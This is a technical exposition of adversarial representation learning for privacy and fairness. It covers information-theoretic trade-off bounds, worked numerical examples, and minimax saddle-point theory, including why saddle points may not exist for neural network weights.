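The measure d runs from 0 to 2. If the family contains the opposite of each of its classifiers, d equals 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the lowest error that any member reaches on equal numbers of examples from the two groups. The 60% code has ε = 0.4 and d = 0.4 if the family can represent the best guess. For the two-entry code, the best linear rule is right for three of the four codes, so d is 1 for linear classifiers, although their V-information is zero. So what a limited classifier detects depends on how it is scored as well as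 on its family. *Learning Generative Adversarial Representations under Fairness and Censoring Constraints* (Liao, Huang and colleagues, 2019) makes the scoring an explicit design choice, varying the adversary's loss function to model different kinds of attacker.

Half the H-divergence is the largest gap between the two groups' acceptance rates that a classifier in the family can produce from the code. *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) defines the optimal adversary as the model with the largest such gap. If the family contains every classifier, this largest gap is the total variation distance between the two groups' codes, which is 0.2 for the 60% code. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) proves that a large H(S | Z) limits the gap for any decision based on the code.

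The bound that motivates domain-adversarial training also uses the H-divergence to measure the difference between domains. The bound also contains a term β, the lowest combined error that a single classifier in the family can achieve on both domains. If no classifier has low error on both, β is large and indistinguishable codes do not guarantee good transfer.

### When the two goals conflict

Whether hiding s makes y harder to predict depends on how the two are related, and Xie and colleagues distinguish two cases. If s is unrelated to y, as the lighting of a photograph is to the identity of the person in it, the encoder can maximise H(S | Z) and minimise H(Y | Z) at once. They call this a win-win equilibrium, and with enough capacity the weight λ (their γ) does not affect it. If s and y are related, as gender and income are, the encoder cannot reach both optima. In this competing equilibrium,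 λ determines the trade-off between hiding s and predicting y.

The win-win case needs slightly more than independence between s and y. Suppose that 10% of people have s = 1, that 20% have y = 1 independently of s, and that the input x records only whether the two labels differ. Then x = 1 for 20% of the people with s = 0 and 80% of those with s = 1. An encoder that sees only x can hide s only by treating x = 0 and x = 1 alike, which also destroys everything x reveals about y. Xie and colleagues avoid this problem by giving their encoder s as well as x, so that it could work out y exactly from the two. The problem also disappears if x alone determines y. *Information Bottleneck under Perfect Privacy* (2026) similarly notes that codes with zero leakage always exist, because a constant code leaks nothing, but that useful ones exist only for some data.

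In an example of the competing case, two groups are of equal size, and y = 1 for 30% of the people with s = 0 and 50% of those with s = 1. The encoder can determine both labels from its input, so it could output y. The task loss would then be zero, but the code would leak 0.03 bits about s. Guessing s = 1 when y = 1 and s = 0 otherwise would be right 60% of the time.

The encoder can avoid leaking s by using three codes. It outputs "yes" for 30% of each group, all with y = 1, and "no" for 50% of each group, all with y = 0. The remaining 20% of each group get the code "unclear", and these people have y = 0 in the first group and y = 1 in the second. Each code is equally common in both groups, so the code is independent of s. However, H(Y | Z) rises from 0 to 0.2 bits, because y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 when the code is "unclear". This encoding does better on the encoder's objective than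 outputting y itself only if λ × 0.03 exceeds 0.2, which requires a λ of about 6.6 or more. With λ = 1, the encoder would still leak s, even against a perfect classifier.

### The minimum cost in errors

No method can do much better than the "unclear" code, as Zhao and Gordon (2019), in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations*, show. Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates, the shares of people with y = 1 in the two groups. If a model's predictions are independent of s, it predicts y = 1 at the same rate q in both groups. Each mistake changes the number of predicted positives by one, so the error rate in a group is at least the distance between q and that group's base rate. Therefore

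error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ |b₀ − q| + |b₁ − q| ≥ |b₀ − b₁|.

The last step holds because a route from b₀ to b₁ through q cannot be shorter than the direct one.

With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the errors sum to at least 0.2. A model with q = 0.3 can be perfect on the first group but is wrong for at least 20% of the second, and the reverse holds for q = 0.5. With q = 0.4, each group has an error of at least 10%. The minimum sum is higher if q is below 0.3 or above 0.5. A model that predicts y = 1 for "unclear" reaches the minimum of 0.2, with errors of 20% and 0%.

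At least one group must have an error rate of at least half the difference in base rates, here 10%. The overall error rate can be much lower. If the first group makes up 90% of the population, a model with q = 0.3 can have an overall error of 2% while it misclassifies a fifth of the minority. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) therefore considers equal error rates as an alternative goal, which a perfect predictor satisfies even when base rates differ.

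Zhao and Gordon extend the result to partial removal, where the two errors sum to at least the difference in base rates minus the total variation distance between the groups' codes. When the encoder outputs y itself, that distance is 0.2 and the lower bound falls to zero. In this example, allowing a leak of 0.03 bits reduces the sum of the errors from 0.2 to zero.

The same calculation applies to domain adaptation if s is the domain. If 30% of the old reviews and 50% of the new ones are positive, a classifier that uses domain-independent codes has error rates on the two sets that sum to at least 0.2. Even if it is perfect on the old reviews, it misclassifies at least 20% of the new ones.

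Zhao and Gordon trained a network to predict income from the Adult census records, with an adversary for gender, and tried several weights on the adversarial term. The base rates for men and women differ by 0.197, so under exact parity the error rates for the two groups must sum to at least 0.197.

| Adversarial weight | Overall error | Sum of the groups' errors | Gap in acceptance rates |
|---|---|---|---|
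| none | 0.157 | 0.275 | 0.189 |
| 0.1 | 0.159 | 0.278 | 0.190 |
| 1 | 0.162 | 0.286 | 0.113 |
| 5 | 0.166 | 0.295 | 0.032 |
| 50 | 0.201 | 0.360 | 0.028 |

The ordinary network's errors already exceed the minimum, so we can't predict from the theorem alone how much removal will increase error. A weight of 5 closed most of the gap and raised overall error by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight to 50 added another 3.5 points of error and barely changed the gap.

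### The trade-off theorem for information obfuscation

Zhao and colleagues state the trade-off in terms of an attacker's inference advantage A. This is the same largest gap as before, taken over all classifiers that guess s from z. Let D be the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the groups' distributions of y, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to 1. If A is at most D, the theorem gives

error in group 0 + error in group 1 ≥ ½(√D − √A)².

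For base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, D is 0.03. With A = 0 the errors must therefore sum to at least 0.015, compared with 0.2 from Zhao and Gordon's argument. For any task label with two values, D never exceeds the difference in base rates, so Zhao and Gordon's simpler bound is always at least as strong. A companion theorem, which limits the sum of the two groups' accuracies to 2 − D/3 + A, is weaker for the same reason.

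Zhao and colleagues compared nine methods on the Adult records and a set of face photographs, and found that none combined the best protection with the best accuracy. Gradient reversal, alternating training and maximum entropy were among the most protective, although the last two lost much accuracy at large weights. Two methods from differential privacy, which add random noise to the data or to the training gradients, either removed both the useful and the sensitive information or left both in place.

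### Sharper bounds from 2025 and 2026

When the task is reconstruction, the code z should keep as much information about the input x as possible. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) shows that a code that leaks nothing about the label s can keep at most H(X | S) bits, the information in x beyond the label. Suppose x is one of eight equally likely photographs, four of them smiling, so that H(X) is 3 bits and H(X | S) is 2. An encoder that pairs each smiling photograph with a different non-smiling one, and gives both the same code, keeps 2 bits and leaks none. A code that keeps 2.5 bits must leak at least 0.5. A code reaches the limit only if z and s together determine x. Autoencoders that give the decoder the label separately, such as Fader Networks, aim for this.

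For prediction tasks, *Information-Theoretic Fairness with A Bounded Statistical Parity Constraint* (2025) tightens earlier lower bounds on how much task information a code can keep without leakage, adds upper bounds, and shows that allowing some leakage can increase this amount. *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases* (2025) proves more generally that, when test data follow the same distribution as the training data, removal cannot both take out sensitive information that an ordinary encoder would have used and keep everything relevant to the task. If accuracy on such data is the only aim, there is no reason to hide the label.

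For fairness, Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, require codes to be independent of the group both overall and among people with the same outcome y. If the groups have different base rates of y = 1, such codes contain no information about y. Let P₁ and P₀ be the shares of people with y = 1 and y = 0 who receive a given code. These shares are the same in both groups because the code is independent of the group among people with the same outcome. The code's frequency in a group with base rate b is then bP₁ + (1 − b)P₀, and the two groups' frequencies differ by (b₁ − b₀)(P₁ − P₀). Overall independence makes this difference zero, and the base rates differ, so P₁ = P₀ for every code.

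The adversarial game requires only that the code be independent of the group overall, so the code can still be useful. The "unclear" code is an example, but it treats the two groups differently among people with the same outcome. When y = 0, it assigns "unclear" to 29% of the first group and none of the second.

Matsui Smola and Smola also derive how much signal remains when both conditions hold only approximately. For a yes-or-no decision, let the signal be the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate within a group. Let ε be the gap in acceptance rates between groups, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in true-positive and false-positive rates. Then

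signal ≤ (ε + ρ)/|b₀ − b₁|.

With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, a decision equal to y has ε = 0.2, ρ = 0 and a signal of 1, which is exactly on this line. Replacing the decision with a constant for a random half of the people halves both ε and the signal, so it stays on the line. In general, decisions can reach the line only up to the largest signal possible when the true-positive rate is the same in both groups and so is the false-positive rate.

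Matsui Smola and Smola compared the bound with three kinds of fair encoder, including Edwards and Storkey's adversarial method, on the Adult records, the Compas data and a set of Californian income records. Most of the encoders fell well below the bound, so the theorem explains only part of the signal they lost.

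## Saddle points and when there is exactly one

In the analysis so far, the encoder chose a code first and a perfect classifier then responded. During training, neither network goes first, because each keeps adjusting to the other. The natural place for training to settle is a saddle point, a pair of choices where neither player can gain by changing only its own choice.

Let v be the encoder's choice, w the classifier's and L(v, w) the payoff, which the encoder maximises and the classifier minimises. The pair (v*, w*) is a saddle point if

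L(v, w*) ≤ L(v*, w*) ≤ L(v*, w) for every v and every w.

The left inequality means that no encoder achieves a higher payoff than v* against the classifier w*, and the right inequality means that no classifier achieves a lower payoff than w* against the encoder v*. For example, the payoff w² − v² has a saddle point at (0, 0), where its graph curves down in the encoder's direction and up in the classifier's, like a horse's saddle.

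### Who moves first

Romanelli, Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi (2019), in *Optimal Obfuscation Mechanisms via Machine Learning*, use a small example in which Alice is at location a and Bob is at location b. The encoder reports a location for each of them, and the classifier guesses from the report whose it is. Suppose that the encoder reports a for Alice with probability t_A and for Bob with probability t_B. The classifier guesses "Alice" with probability α when it receives a and β when it receives b. If the two people are equally common, the classifier's error rate is

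½ + ½vw, where v = t_B − t_A and w = α − β.

Suppose the encoder cannot randomise and must choose either honest reports (v = −1) or swapped reports (v = 1). If the encoder commits first, the classifier learns which it chose and makes no errors. If the classifier commits first, its best choice is w = 0, which ignores the report and is wrong half the time. Any other w lets the encoder push the error above ½. Calder (2025), in *An Elementary Proof of a Minimax Theorem*, uses the same payoff vw and the same two choices for v to show that the order of play can matter.

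The value of the game when the encoder commits first is the max-min, max over v of [min over w of L(v, w)]. When the classifier commits first, it is the min-max, min over w of [max over v of L(v, w)]. The max-min is never larger. For any v and w,

min over w′ of L(v, w′) ≤ L(v, w) ≤ max over v′ of L(v′, w).

The left side depends only on v and the right side only on w, so the largest left side cannot exceed the smallest right side. A player is therefore never worse off moving second.

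The max-min is the relevant value for hiding a label. *Finding Solutions to Generative Adversarial Privacy* (2018) assumes that the adversary knows the encoder, perhaps from a publication or a leak, and can run it on public data to learn how codes relate to labels. Calmon and Fawaz make the same worst-case assumption in *Privacy Against Statistical Inference* (2012). Romanelli and colleagues describe the encoder as the leader in a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits and the other follows.

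A saddle point exists exactly when the max-min equals the min-max and each player has a first move that attains its value. If (v*, w*) is a saddle point, then

min-max ≤ max over v of L(v, w*) = L(v*, w*) = min over w of L(v*, w) ≤ max-min,

and since the max-min cannot be larger, all of these are equal. For the converse, let v* and w* be the players' best first moves. L(v*, w*) is at least the max-min and at most the min-max. If these are equal, neither player can improve on L(v*, w*) alone. At a saddle point, then, the encoder loses nothing by revealing its choice. Without one, the encoder may still have a best first move, but no single classifier is both a best response to that move and one that leaves the encoder no reason to change it.

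### The minimax theorem

The minimax theorem gives conditions under which the order of play does not matter:

- Each player's set of choices is convex, which means that it contains every point on the line between any two of its members.
- At least one of the two sets is compact, which in finite dimensions means closed and bounded.
- The payoff is continuous.
- The payoff is concave in the encoder's choice for each fixed w, and convex in the classifier's choice for each fixed v.

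The two values are then equal. If both sets are compact, the players also attain them, so a saddle point exists.

John von Neumann published the first such theorem in 1928. It is usually stated for players who choose probabilities over finitely many actions, with a payoff linear in each player's probabilities. Frenk, Kassay and Kolumbán (2002), in *Equivalent Results in Minimax Theory*, point out that the 1928 article already covered more general payoffs, and suggest that the linear case became famous because von Neumann's later book with Oskar Morgenstern mentioned only that case. Sion (1958), in *On General Minimax Theorems*, weakened the conditions on the payoff. It is enough that, for every level c, the encoder's choices that give at least c form a convex set, and so do the classifier's choices that give at most c. Continuity can also be replaced by a one-sided version for each player.

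Each condition matters. The encoder that could only report honestly or swap had only two possible values of v, which do not form a convex set. If it may randomise, v can take any value from −1 to 1. At v = 0 the classifier is wrong half the time whatever it does, so the value is ½ whichever player moves first. The concavity condition fails for the payoff (v − w)², with both choices between 0 and 1, because this payoff is convex in the encoder's choice v. If the classifier moves second, it copies v and the payoff is 0. If it moves first, its best choice is w = ½, and the encoder can then reach ¼.

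Sion's example of why continuity is needed also uses choices between 0 and 1. The payoff is 0 if w = 0 and v < ½, or if w = 1 and v ≥ ½, and it is 1 otherwise. A classifier that moves second can always get 0, and an encoder that moves second can always get 1. The payoff meets Sion's weaker version of the convexity condition, so the theorem fails only because the payoff jumps at v = ½.

When only one player's set is compact, the two values are equal, but the other player may not attain its value. In the version Frenk and colleagues state, the maximising player's set is compact, so the maximum is attained but the minimum may only be approached. A logistic classifier whose score can be any real number has this problem. If a code separates smiling from non-smiling faces perfectly, larger scores bring the loss closer to zero, but no score makes it exactly zero.

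Calder uses little more than calculus to prove that a saddle point exists for compact convex sets. For a pair (v, w) and an alternative pair (a, b), let the gap be L(a, w) − L(v, b), the payoff if only the encoder switches minus the payoff if only the classifier does. At a saddle point no gap is positive, since L(a, w) ≤ L(v, w) ≤ L(v, b). Conversely, if no gap is positive, setting b = w gives the left inequality of the definition and setting a = v gives the right one.

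Let G(v, w) be the sum (strictly, the integral) of the squared positive gaps over all alternatives. G is continuous on a compact set, so it has a minimum. To prove that this minimum is zero, suppose G is positive at (v, w), and consider small moves from there towards each alternative pair (a, b), weighted by the size of its positive gap. Because the payoff is convex-concave, each gap after a move is at most a weighted average of the old gap and the gap measured from (a, b). The gap from one pair to another is minus the gap in the opposite direction, so the new contributions cancel in the weighted average over moves, and G decreases on average. At least one move therefore lowers G, so a positive value cannot be the minimum.

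### Existence is not uniqueness

A convex-concave payoff can have many saddle points. For example, if the payoff is constant, every pair (w, v) is a saddle point. If the payoff is strictly convex in w and strictly concave in v, it has at most one. Strictness means that the graph has no straight segments in either player's direction.

The proof exchanges the coordinates of two supposed saddle points, (v₁, w₁) and (v₂, w₂):

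L(v₁, w₁) ≤ L(v₁, w₂) ≤ L(v₂, w₂) ≤ L(v₂, w₁) ≤ L(v₁, w₁).

The steps hold in turn because w₁ is the best response to v₁, v₂ to w₂, w₂ to v₂, and v₁ to w₁. The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all its terms are equal. Hence w₁ and w₂ are both best responses to v₁. If they differed, strict convexity would give the point halfway between them a lower payoff than either, which is impossible. So w₁ = w₂, and strict concavity gives v₁ = v₂ in the same way.

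The chain of inequalities does not use convexity, so in any zero-sum game all saddle points have the same payoff, and the encoder's part of one combines with the classifier's part of another to form a saddle point. The two halves of the argument are also independent. Strict convexity in w alone makes the classifier's part unique, but the encoder's part may not be.

A strictly convex-concave payoff may have no saddle point. For example, e^w − e^v is strictly convex in w and strictly concave in v, but if both variables can be any real number, each player can always gain by lowering its own variable. Strong convexity and concavity, which require at least a fixed positive amount of curvature everywhere, rule this out. *Competing Against Equilibria in Zero-Sum Games with Evolving Payoffs* (2019) gives the standard result that a strongly convex-concave payoff on compact convex sets has exactly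 one saddle point. *On gradient descent-ascent flows in metric spaces* (2025) proves existence and uniqueness under strong convexity-concavity without requiring compactness.

Strictness guarantees a unique saddle point but isn't necessary for one. The payoff vw, with v and w between −1 and 1, is linear in each variable, yet its only saddle point is (0, 0). If w were positive, the encoder's best response would be v = 1, but the classifier's best response to that is w = −1. A negative w fails in the same way. If w = 0 and v is not 0, the classifier can do better by changing w.

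In the example of Alice and Bob, v and w are differences between probabilities, and v = 0 only means that t_A = t_B. The encoder may report a for both people always, never or half the time. Romanelli and colleagues list these three strategies as equivalent equilibria, and any other shared probability also works. The classifier's strategy is not unique either, because every choice with α = β gives the same error rate. The game therefore has one saddle point when described by the two differences and infinitely many when described by the four probabilities.

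### Removal without a task term

The minimax theorem applies to label removal if the players choose probabilities directly instead of network weights. Suppose there are finitely many inputs x and K codes z. The encoder chooses q(z | x), the probability of each code given each input. The classifier chooses D(s | z), the probability it assigns to each label s given each code. Huang, Kairouz and colleagues (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Privacy*, call such a classifier a soft decision rule, as opposed to a hard one that names a single label.

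The entries of D must be at least some small ε > 0. Without this floor, the classifier could give the true label a probability of zero and have an infinite loss. The floor must be lower than the frequency of the rarest label, so that the classifier can still output the base rates p(s). Both players then have compact convex sets. In particular, the average of two encoders is also an encoder, one that tosses a coin to decide which of the two to use. With no task term, the payoff is the cross-entropy

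L(q, D) = −Σ p(x, s) q(z | x) log D(s | z),

where the sum is over all inputs, labels and codes, and p(x, s) is the fixed distribution of the data. The entries of q appear only as multipliers, so L is linear in q, and therefore concave. The function −log is convex, so L is convex in D. A saddle point therefore exists.

The players are at a saddle point when the classifier outputs the base rates at every code and the encoder uses any code independent of s. The encoder cannot gain by changing alone, because this classifier's loss is the base-rate loss H(S) whatever the encoder does. The classifier cannot gain either, because no classifier can get below H(S) when the code is independent of s. All saddle points have the same payoff, so each has value H(S).

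Every saddle point has the same classifier, which outputs the base rates p(s) at all K codes, including codes that the encoder never uses. This is because no encoder can raise the loss above H(S) at a saddle point. An encoder that sends every input to a single code z, which could be any code, gives a loss of −Σ p(s) log D(s | z). That is above H(S) unless D(s | z) equals p(s) for every label. If half the people are smiling and the classifier outputs 0.6 for smiling at an unused code, sending everyone to that code raises the loss from 0.693 to 0.714.

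The encoder's part of a saddle point can be any code that is independent of s, but no other code. If the code depends on s, predicting the base rates is not the classifier's best response, because moving even slightly towards the true probabilities p(s | z) lowers its loss.

This usually leaves a large set of encoders. Suppose there are eight equally likely photographs, four of them smiling, and two codes. Eight numbers describe the encoder, one for each photograph's probability of getting code 1. The code is independent of the smile exactly when the average probability over the four smiling photographs equals the average over the other four. This one equation leaves seven numbers that can vary. It holds for an encoder that always outputs code 0, for one that outputs codes at random, and for one that gives code 1 to the photographs with hats, if two smiling and two non-smiling people wear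 them. The payoff is 0.69 for all three, although only the last code is useful.

### Terms that single out one encoder

Adding a term that is strictly concave in q makes the encoder's part of the saddle point unique. One such term is τ times the average entropy of the code given the input, provided that τ is positive and every input has positive probability. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) obtains a unique saddle point by using an entropy regulariser in a game between a learner and an adversary, where the payoff is linear in the adversary's choice. For label removal, however, the entropy term selects the encoder that outputs each of the K codes with probability 1/K for every input, which hides the label perfectly but makes the code useless for anything else.

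The payoff can instead penalize the encoder for departing from a useful reference encoder r(z | x). Subtracting this penalty, τ times the average KL divergence of q(z | x) from r(z | x), also makes the payoff strictly concave in q. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) applies such a penalty to a two-policy game whose payoff is linear in each policy before the penalty, and proves that the equilibrium is unique.

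Suppose the reference encoder in the Alice and Bob example reports the true location 90% of the time. With cross-entropy as the payoff and τ = 1, the game has a unique saddle point, where the encoder reports the true location 75% of the time and the classifier gives a probability of 0.75 to the person a report points to. Lowering τ to 0.1 makes the encoder report the true location only about 55% of the time. Some leakage remains at any positive τ, because the penalty discourages the encoder from moving away from a reference that leaks.

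Creswell and colleagues use a variational autoencoder, whose penalty on the code's distribution is of the same type. Its reference is a normal distribution that does not depend on the input, so by itself the penalty favours a code that is pure noise.

Another way to keep the code useful is to limit the distortion, which is the average of a fixed penalty d(x, z) for outputting z when the input is x. This average is linear in q, so the encoders that meet the limit form a compact convex set, and the game still has a saddle point. The game's value is the largest H(S | Z) that an allowed encoder can reach, if the classifier's floor is low enough not to affect it. Calmon and Fawaz show that finding the best encoder under such a limit is a convex program, which standard solvers handle efficiently, and that more limits of the same kind can be added.

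Suppose that at most 10% of reports about Alice and Bob may be false. At the saddle point, the classifier gives a probability of 0.9 to the person a report indicates. A false report raises its loss from 0.105 to 2.303, so the encoder misreports as often as it is allowed to, and the value is 0.325. Against this classifier, the encoder would produce the same loss by misreporting Alice 20% of the time and Bob never. But the classifier could then lower its loss by changing its probabilities, because only Alice could have produced the report a. The classifier's probabilities are optimal only if the encoder misreports each person 10% of the time. This game has exactly one saddle point, although its payoff is linear in q.

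Huang and colleagues used a network to hide gender in 1,940 greyscale photographs of faces by adding noise that it had learned to generate. They required the average distortion between the altered and original images to stay below a limit. As they loosened the limit, the adversary's accuracy at recognising gender fell.

A table q(z | x) is practical only for small problems. Romanelli and colleagues note that reporting locations on a grid of 50 by 50 cells requires more than six million probabilities, about the limit for current solvers, and a grid of 260 by 260 requires 4.5 billion. They trained a network instead, with an information-based loss for the encoder in place of cross-entropy. On synthetic data, where they could work out the optimum, the best possible attacker was wrong 74% of the time against the trained encoder and 75% against the optimal one under a loose distortion limit. Under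 a tight limit the figures were 42% and 50%. The existence argument above does not apply to a network's weights, because they do not enter the payoff linearly as the entries of q do.

### A task network trained alongside the encoder

Most adversarial methods measure usefulness with a decoder or task predictor that trains together with the encoder. With r(y | z) now standing for the task predictor's output, the payoff of the full game becomes

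V(q, r, D) = λL(q, D) + Σ p(x, y) q(z | x) log r(y | z),

and the encoder and task predictor maximise it together. The second term is linear in q when r is fixed and concave in r when q is fixed, but it is not concave in the two together, because it multiplies one by a function of the other.

The payoff vw shows why this matters. It is linear in v and in w separately, but along the diagonal v = w it equals v², which curves upwards. If opponents control v and w, neither can move along the diagonal alone. A maximising side that controls both can, so its payoff is no longer concave.

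Suppose the task is to predict whether a person wears a hat, half the people wear one, and hats are unrelated to smiling. One encoder outputs 1 for a hat and 0 otherwise, and its predictor gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99. Another encoder swaps the two codes, and its predictor swaps its answers to match. Both encoder-predictor pairs have a task loss of 0.01. Halfway between them, the encoder outputs codes at random, the predictor gives each answer a probability of 0.5, and the task loss is 0.69. Concavity would require the halfway pair to do at least as well as the average of the other two, but its loss is much higher. The same swap gives a counterexample for a decoder that rebuilds the input.

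A saddle point can still exist. In the hat example, if the predictor's probabilities cannot go above 0.99, each pair forms a saddle point with a classifier that outputs the base rates. The game then has at least two saddle points, and the point halfway between them is not a saddle point.

If hiding the label conflicts with the task, there may be no saddle point, because any saddle point of this game hides the label completely. Suppose (q, r) and D form a saddle point. The encoder can permute its codes, and if the predictor permutes its answers to match, the task loss stays the same. Across all permutations, each code's share of people is paired equally often with the classifier's outputs for every code. The average cross-entropy is then the mean over codes z of −Σ p(s) log D(s | z), which is at least H(S), so at least one permutation gives the classifier a loss of H(S) or more. Since the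 encoder cannot gain by deviating from a saddle point, the loss must already be at least H(S). It cannot be higher, because the classifier could switch to the base rates. The base rates are therefore a best response to q, which is true only if the code is independent of s.

In the earlier example, where two equal groups have base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 for y = 1, the best code always leaks. The code with an "unclear" category hides the group at a task loss of 0.2 bits, the lowest of any code independent of the group. Moving 1% of the first group from "unclear" to "no" reduces the task loss by about 0.005 bits and leaks about 0.0001 bits. This improves the encoder's objective for any λ up to about 40, and smaller moves improve it at larger λ, because the leak shrinks with the square of the fraction moved. A saddle point would have to be the encoder's best first move and leak nothing, so this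 game has none at any positive λ.

In this example, the competing equilibrium that Xie and colleagues describe for related labels is therefore the best encoder to commit to before the classifier and the task predictor respond, not a saddle point. Hamm formulates the problem in this order, searching for the encoder with the best weighted difference between the two losses once each network has responded. This formulation still makes sense when no saddle point exists.

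Even in that order, the encoder's problem is not concave. When both networks respond perfectly, its objective is λH(S | Z) − H(Y | Z). Both entropies are concave in q, so subtracting the second adds a convex part, and the objective can have several local maxima. Makhdoumi, Salamatian and colleagues (2014), in *From the Information Bottleneck to the Privacy Funnel*, make the same point about distortion limits. The problem is convex when the distortion measure is fixed, but not when it is the log-loss of the best possible reconstruction, which depends on the encoder. They call this second version the privacy funnel. Their greedy algorithm starts with a separate code for every input and repeatedly merges the two codes whose merger removes the most information about the hidden label, as long as enough information about the input remains. They give no guarantee that the final encoder is the best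 overall.

Pretraining and freezing the decoder or task predictor restores the convex-concave structure. The frozen network's output for each code is fixed, so the task term is linear in q and a saddle point exists. But the encoder can then use only codes that the frozen network already maps to the correct output.

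## Why the conditions fail for network weights

In the game over probabilities, averaging two encoders also averages their payoffs against any fixed classifier. But averaging the weights of two networks produces a third network, whose payoff may be above or below the average of the other two.

### Hamm's argument

Hamm shows that the convex-concave structure is lost even when the encoder and the classifier are both linear. Let the hidden label s be +1 or −1. The encoder multiplies the input x by a matrix to get the code z = Uᵀx, and the classifier computes the score vᵀz. Its loss is ℓ(s vᵀUᵀx), where ℓ is a convex function such as the logistic loss ℓ(a) = log(1 + e^(−a)). The payoff is

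L(U, v) = average over the examples of ℓ(s vᵀUᵀx).

For a fixed classifier v, the quantity inside ℓ is linear in U. A convex function of a linear function is convex, so L is convex in U. By the same reasoning, L is convex in v when U is fixed. The minimax theorem requires L to be convex in v, because the classifier minimises, and concave in U, because the encoder maximises. L meets the first condition but not the second, since it is convex in U. Hamm writes the payoff with its sign reversed and therefore finds it concave in both variables.

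Hamm assumes that the sets of weights are compact and convex, so they meet the conditions. But the payoff does not have the required shape under the squared, logistic or exponential loss. With deeper networks, the payoff is no longer even convex in the classifier's weights, because the score is not linear in them.

Convexity on the maximising side also affects what the encoder learns, because a convex function on a compact convex set reaches its maximum at the edge. Against a fixed classifier, the encoder therefore does best by making the code as misleading as its weights allow, and hiding the label can do no better.

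Hamm concludes that the problem "cannot be a saddle-point problem", but uses that term only for problems with convex-concave payoffs. Because the payoff here is not convex-concave, a saddle point is not guaranteed to exist, though one may.

### The smallest case

A game with one weight on each side can be solved by hand. Let s be +1 or −1 with equal odds. The encoder has a single weight w and outputs z = ws. The classifier has a single weight v and computes the score vz. (Here w belongs to the encoder and v to the classifier, the reverse of the previous section.) Both labels give the same loss, so the payoff is

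L(w, v) = log(1 + e^(−vw)).

The code hides the label only if w = 0. At any other w, the sign of z reveals s with certainty.

The pair (0, 0) is a saddle point. The loss is log 2 whenever v or w is 0, so neither player can gain by moving alone. No other pair is a saddle point, because the encoder can raise the loss if v is not 0 by changing w to make vw more negative, and the classifier can lower it if w is not 0 by changing v to make vw more positive.

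The payoff is nevertheless not convex-concave. The classifier gives the true label probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−vw)), so the second derivative of L with respect to w is v²p(1 − p). This is positive whenever v is not 0, so L is not concave in w. With v = 2, the loss is 2.127 at w = −1 and 0.127 at w = 1, an average of 1.127. A concave payoff would be at least 1.127 at the midpoint w = 0, but the loss there is 0.693. An encoder whose weight was chosen at random from −1 and 1 with equal probability would have an expected loss of 1.127, but no single weight w represents that encoder.

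### A task that pulls the other way

Suppose that a task rewards the encoder for keeping w close to 1. With a task weight k > 0, the payoff becomes

V(w, v) = log(1 + e^(−vw)) − (k/2)(w − 1)².

At a saddle point both slopes must be zero. The slope with respect to v is −w/(1 + e^(vw)), which is zero only at w = 0. At w = 0, the slope with respect to w is k − v/2, so the only candidate is w = 0, v = 2k.

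Changing v from this point cannot lower the classifier's loss, because at w = 0 the loss is the same for every v. The value of v still matters, because the possibility of a higher v offsets the task's effect on the encoder. If v were 0, the encoder would move to w = 1.

To see whether the encoder can gain, fix v = 2k. The slope of V with respect to w simplifies to

k(tanh(kw) − w).

If k is at most 1, tanh(kw) is closer to zero than w, so V falls in both directions away from w = 0 and the candidate is a saddle point. If k is above 1, tanh(kw) exceeds w for small positive w, so w = 0 is a local minimum of V for the player trying to maximize it, and the game has no saddle point.

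When the encoder chooses w first, any w other than 0 lets the classifier bring its loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the encoder's best guaranteed payoff in that case is 0, at w = 1. If the encoder chooses w = 0, the classifier's loss is log 2 and the encoder's payoff is log 2 − k/2. Hiding the label therefore gives the encoder a higher payoff as long as k is below 2 log 2, about 1.39.

| Task weight k | Encoder's best first move | Saddle point |
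|---|---|---|
| Up to 1 | Hide the label (w = 0) | One, at w = 0 and v = 2k |
| Between 1 and 1.39 | Hide the label (w = 0) | None |
| Above 1.39 | Reveal the label (w = 1) | None |

At k = 1.2, for example, an encoder that commits first guarantees itself a payoff of 0.093 by hiding the label. If the classifier commits first, its best choice is v = 2.4, the encoder responds with w = ±0.66, and the payoff rises to 0.117. The max-min and min-max differ, so the order of play matters, but hiding the label is still the right choice for an encoder whose code others will study later.

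Generative adversarial networks can have the same gap. Farnia and Ozdaglar (2020), in *GANs May Have No Nash Equilibria*, study a linear generator too constrained to match the spread of normally distributed data. They prove that several standard versions of the game then have no saddle point, even though one generator is still the best choice when the generator is chosen first.

They also trained three kinds of image-generating network on two image collections, for 200,000 generator steps each, then froze the discriminator and kept training the generator. In all six cases the generator's loss fell quickly and its pictures got worse, so the trained pairs were not saddle points. The same check works for an encoder. If training it further against a frozen classifier raises the payoff, the two were not at a saddle point. In the scalar game with k = 1.2, an encoder at w = 0 trained against a classifier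 frozen at v = 2.4 would move away from 0 after any small perturbation and end at a code that reveals the label.

### Limiting the classifier

Limiting the classifier's weight to −B ≤ v ≤ B can restore the convex-concave structure. The second derivative of V with respect to w is v²p(1 − p) − k. Since p(1 − p) is never more than ¼, this is at most B²/4 − k. If B² < 4k, the payoff is strictly concave in w and still convex in v, so the game has exactly one saddle point.

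At that saddle point the label may no longer be hidden. The classifier needs v = 2k to keep the encoder at w = 0, so the label is fully hidden only if B is at least 2k. If B is smaller, the classifier uses its largest weight, v = B, and the encoder settles at a w between 0 and 1 where

k(1 − w) = B/(1 + e^(Bw)).

With k = 0.5, the payoff is convex-concave for any limit B below about 1.41, and hiding the label requires B to be at least 1, so B = 1.2 meets both conditions. With B = 0.8, the saddle point is at w ≈ 0.29. The limited classifier's loss there is 0.58, not far below the 0.69 of guessing. But the code is 0.29 for one label and −0.29 for the other, so a fresh classifier without the limit would recover every label.

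Both conditions can hold only if 2k ≤ B < 2√k, which requires k < 1. For a stronger task, with k ≥ 1, any limit tight enough to guarantee convex-concavity in this way also leaves the label fully recoverable.

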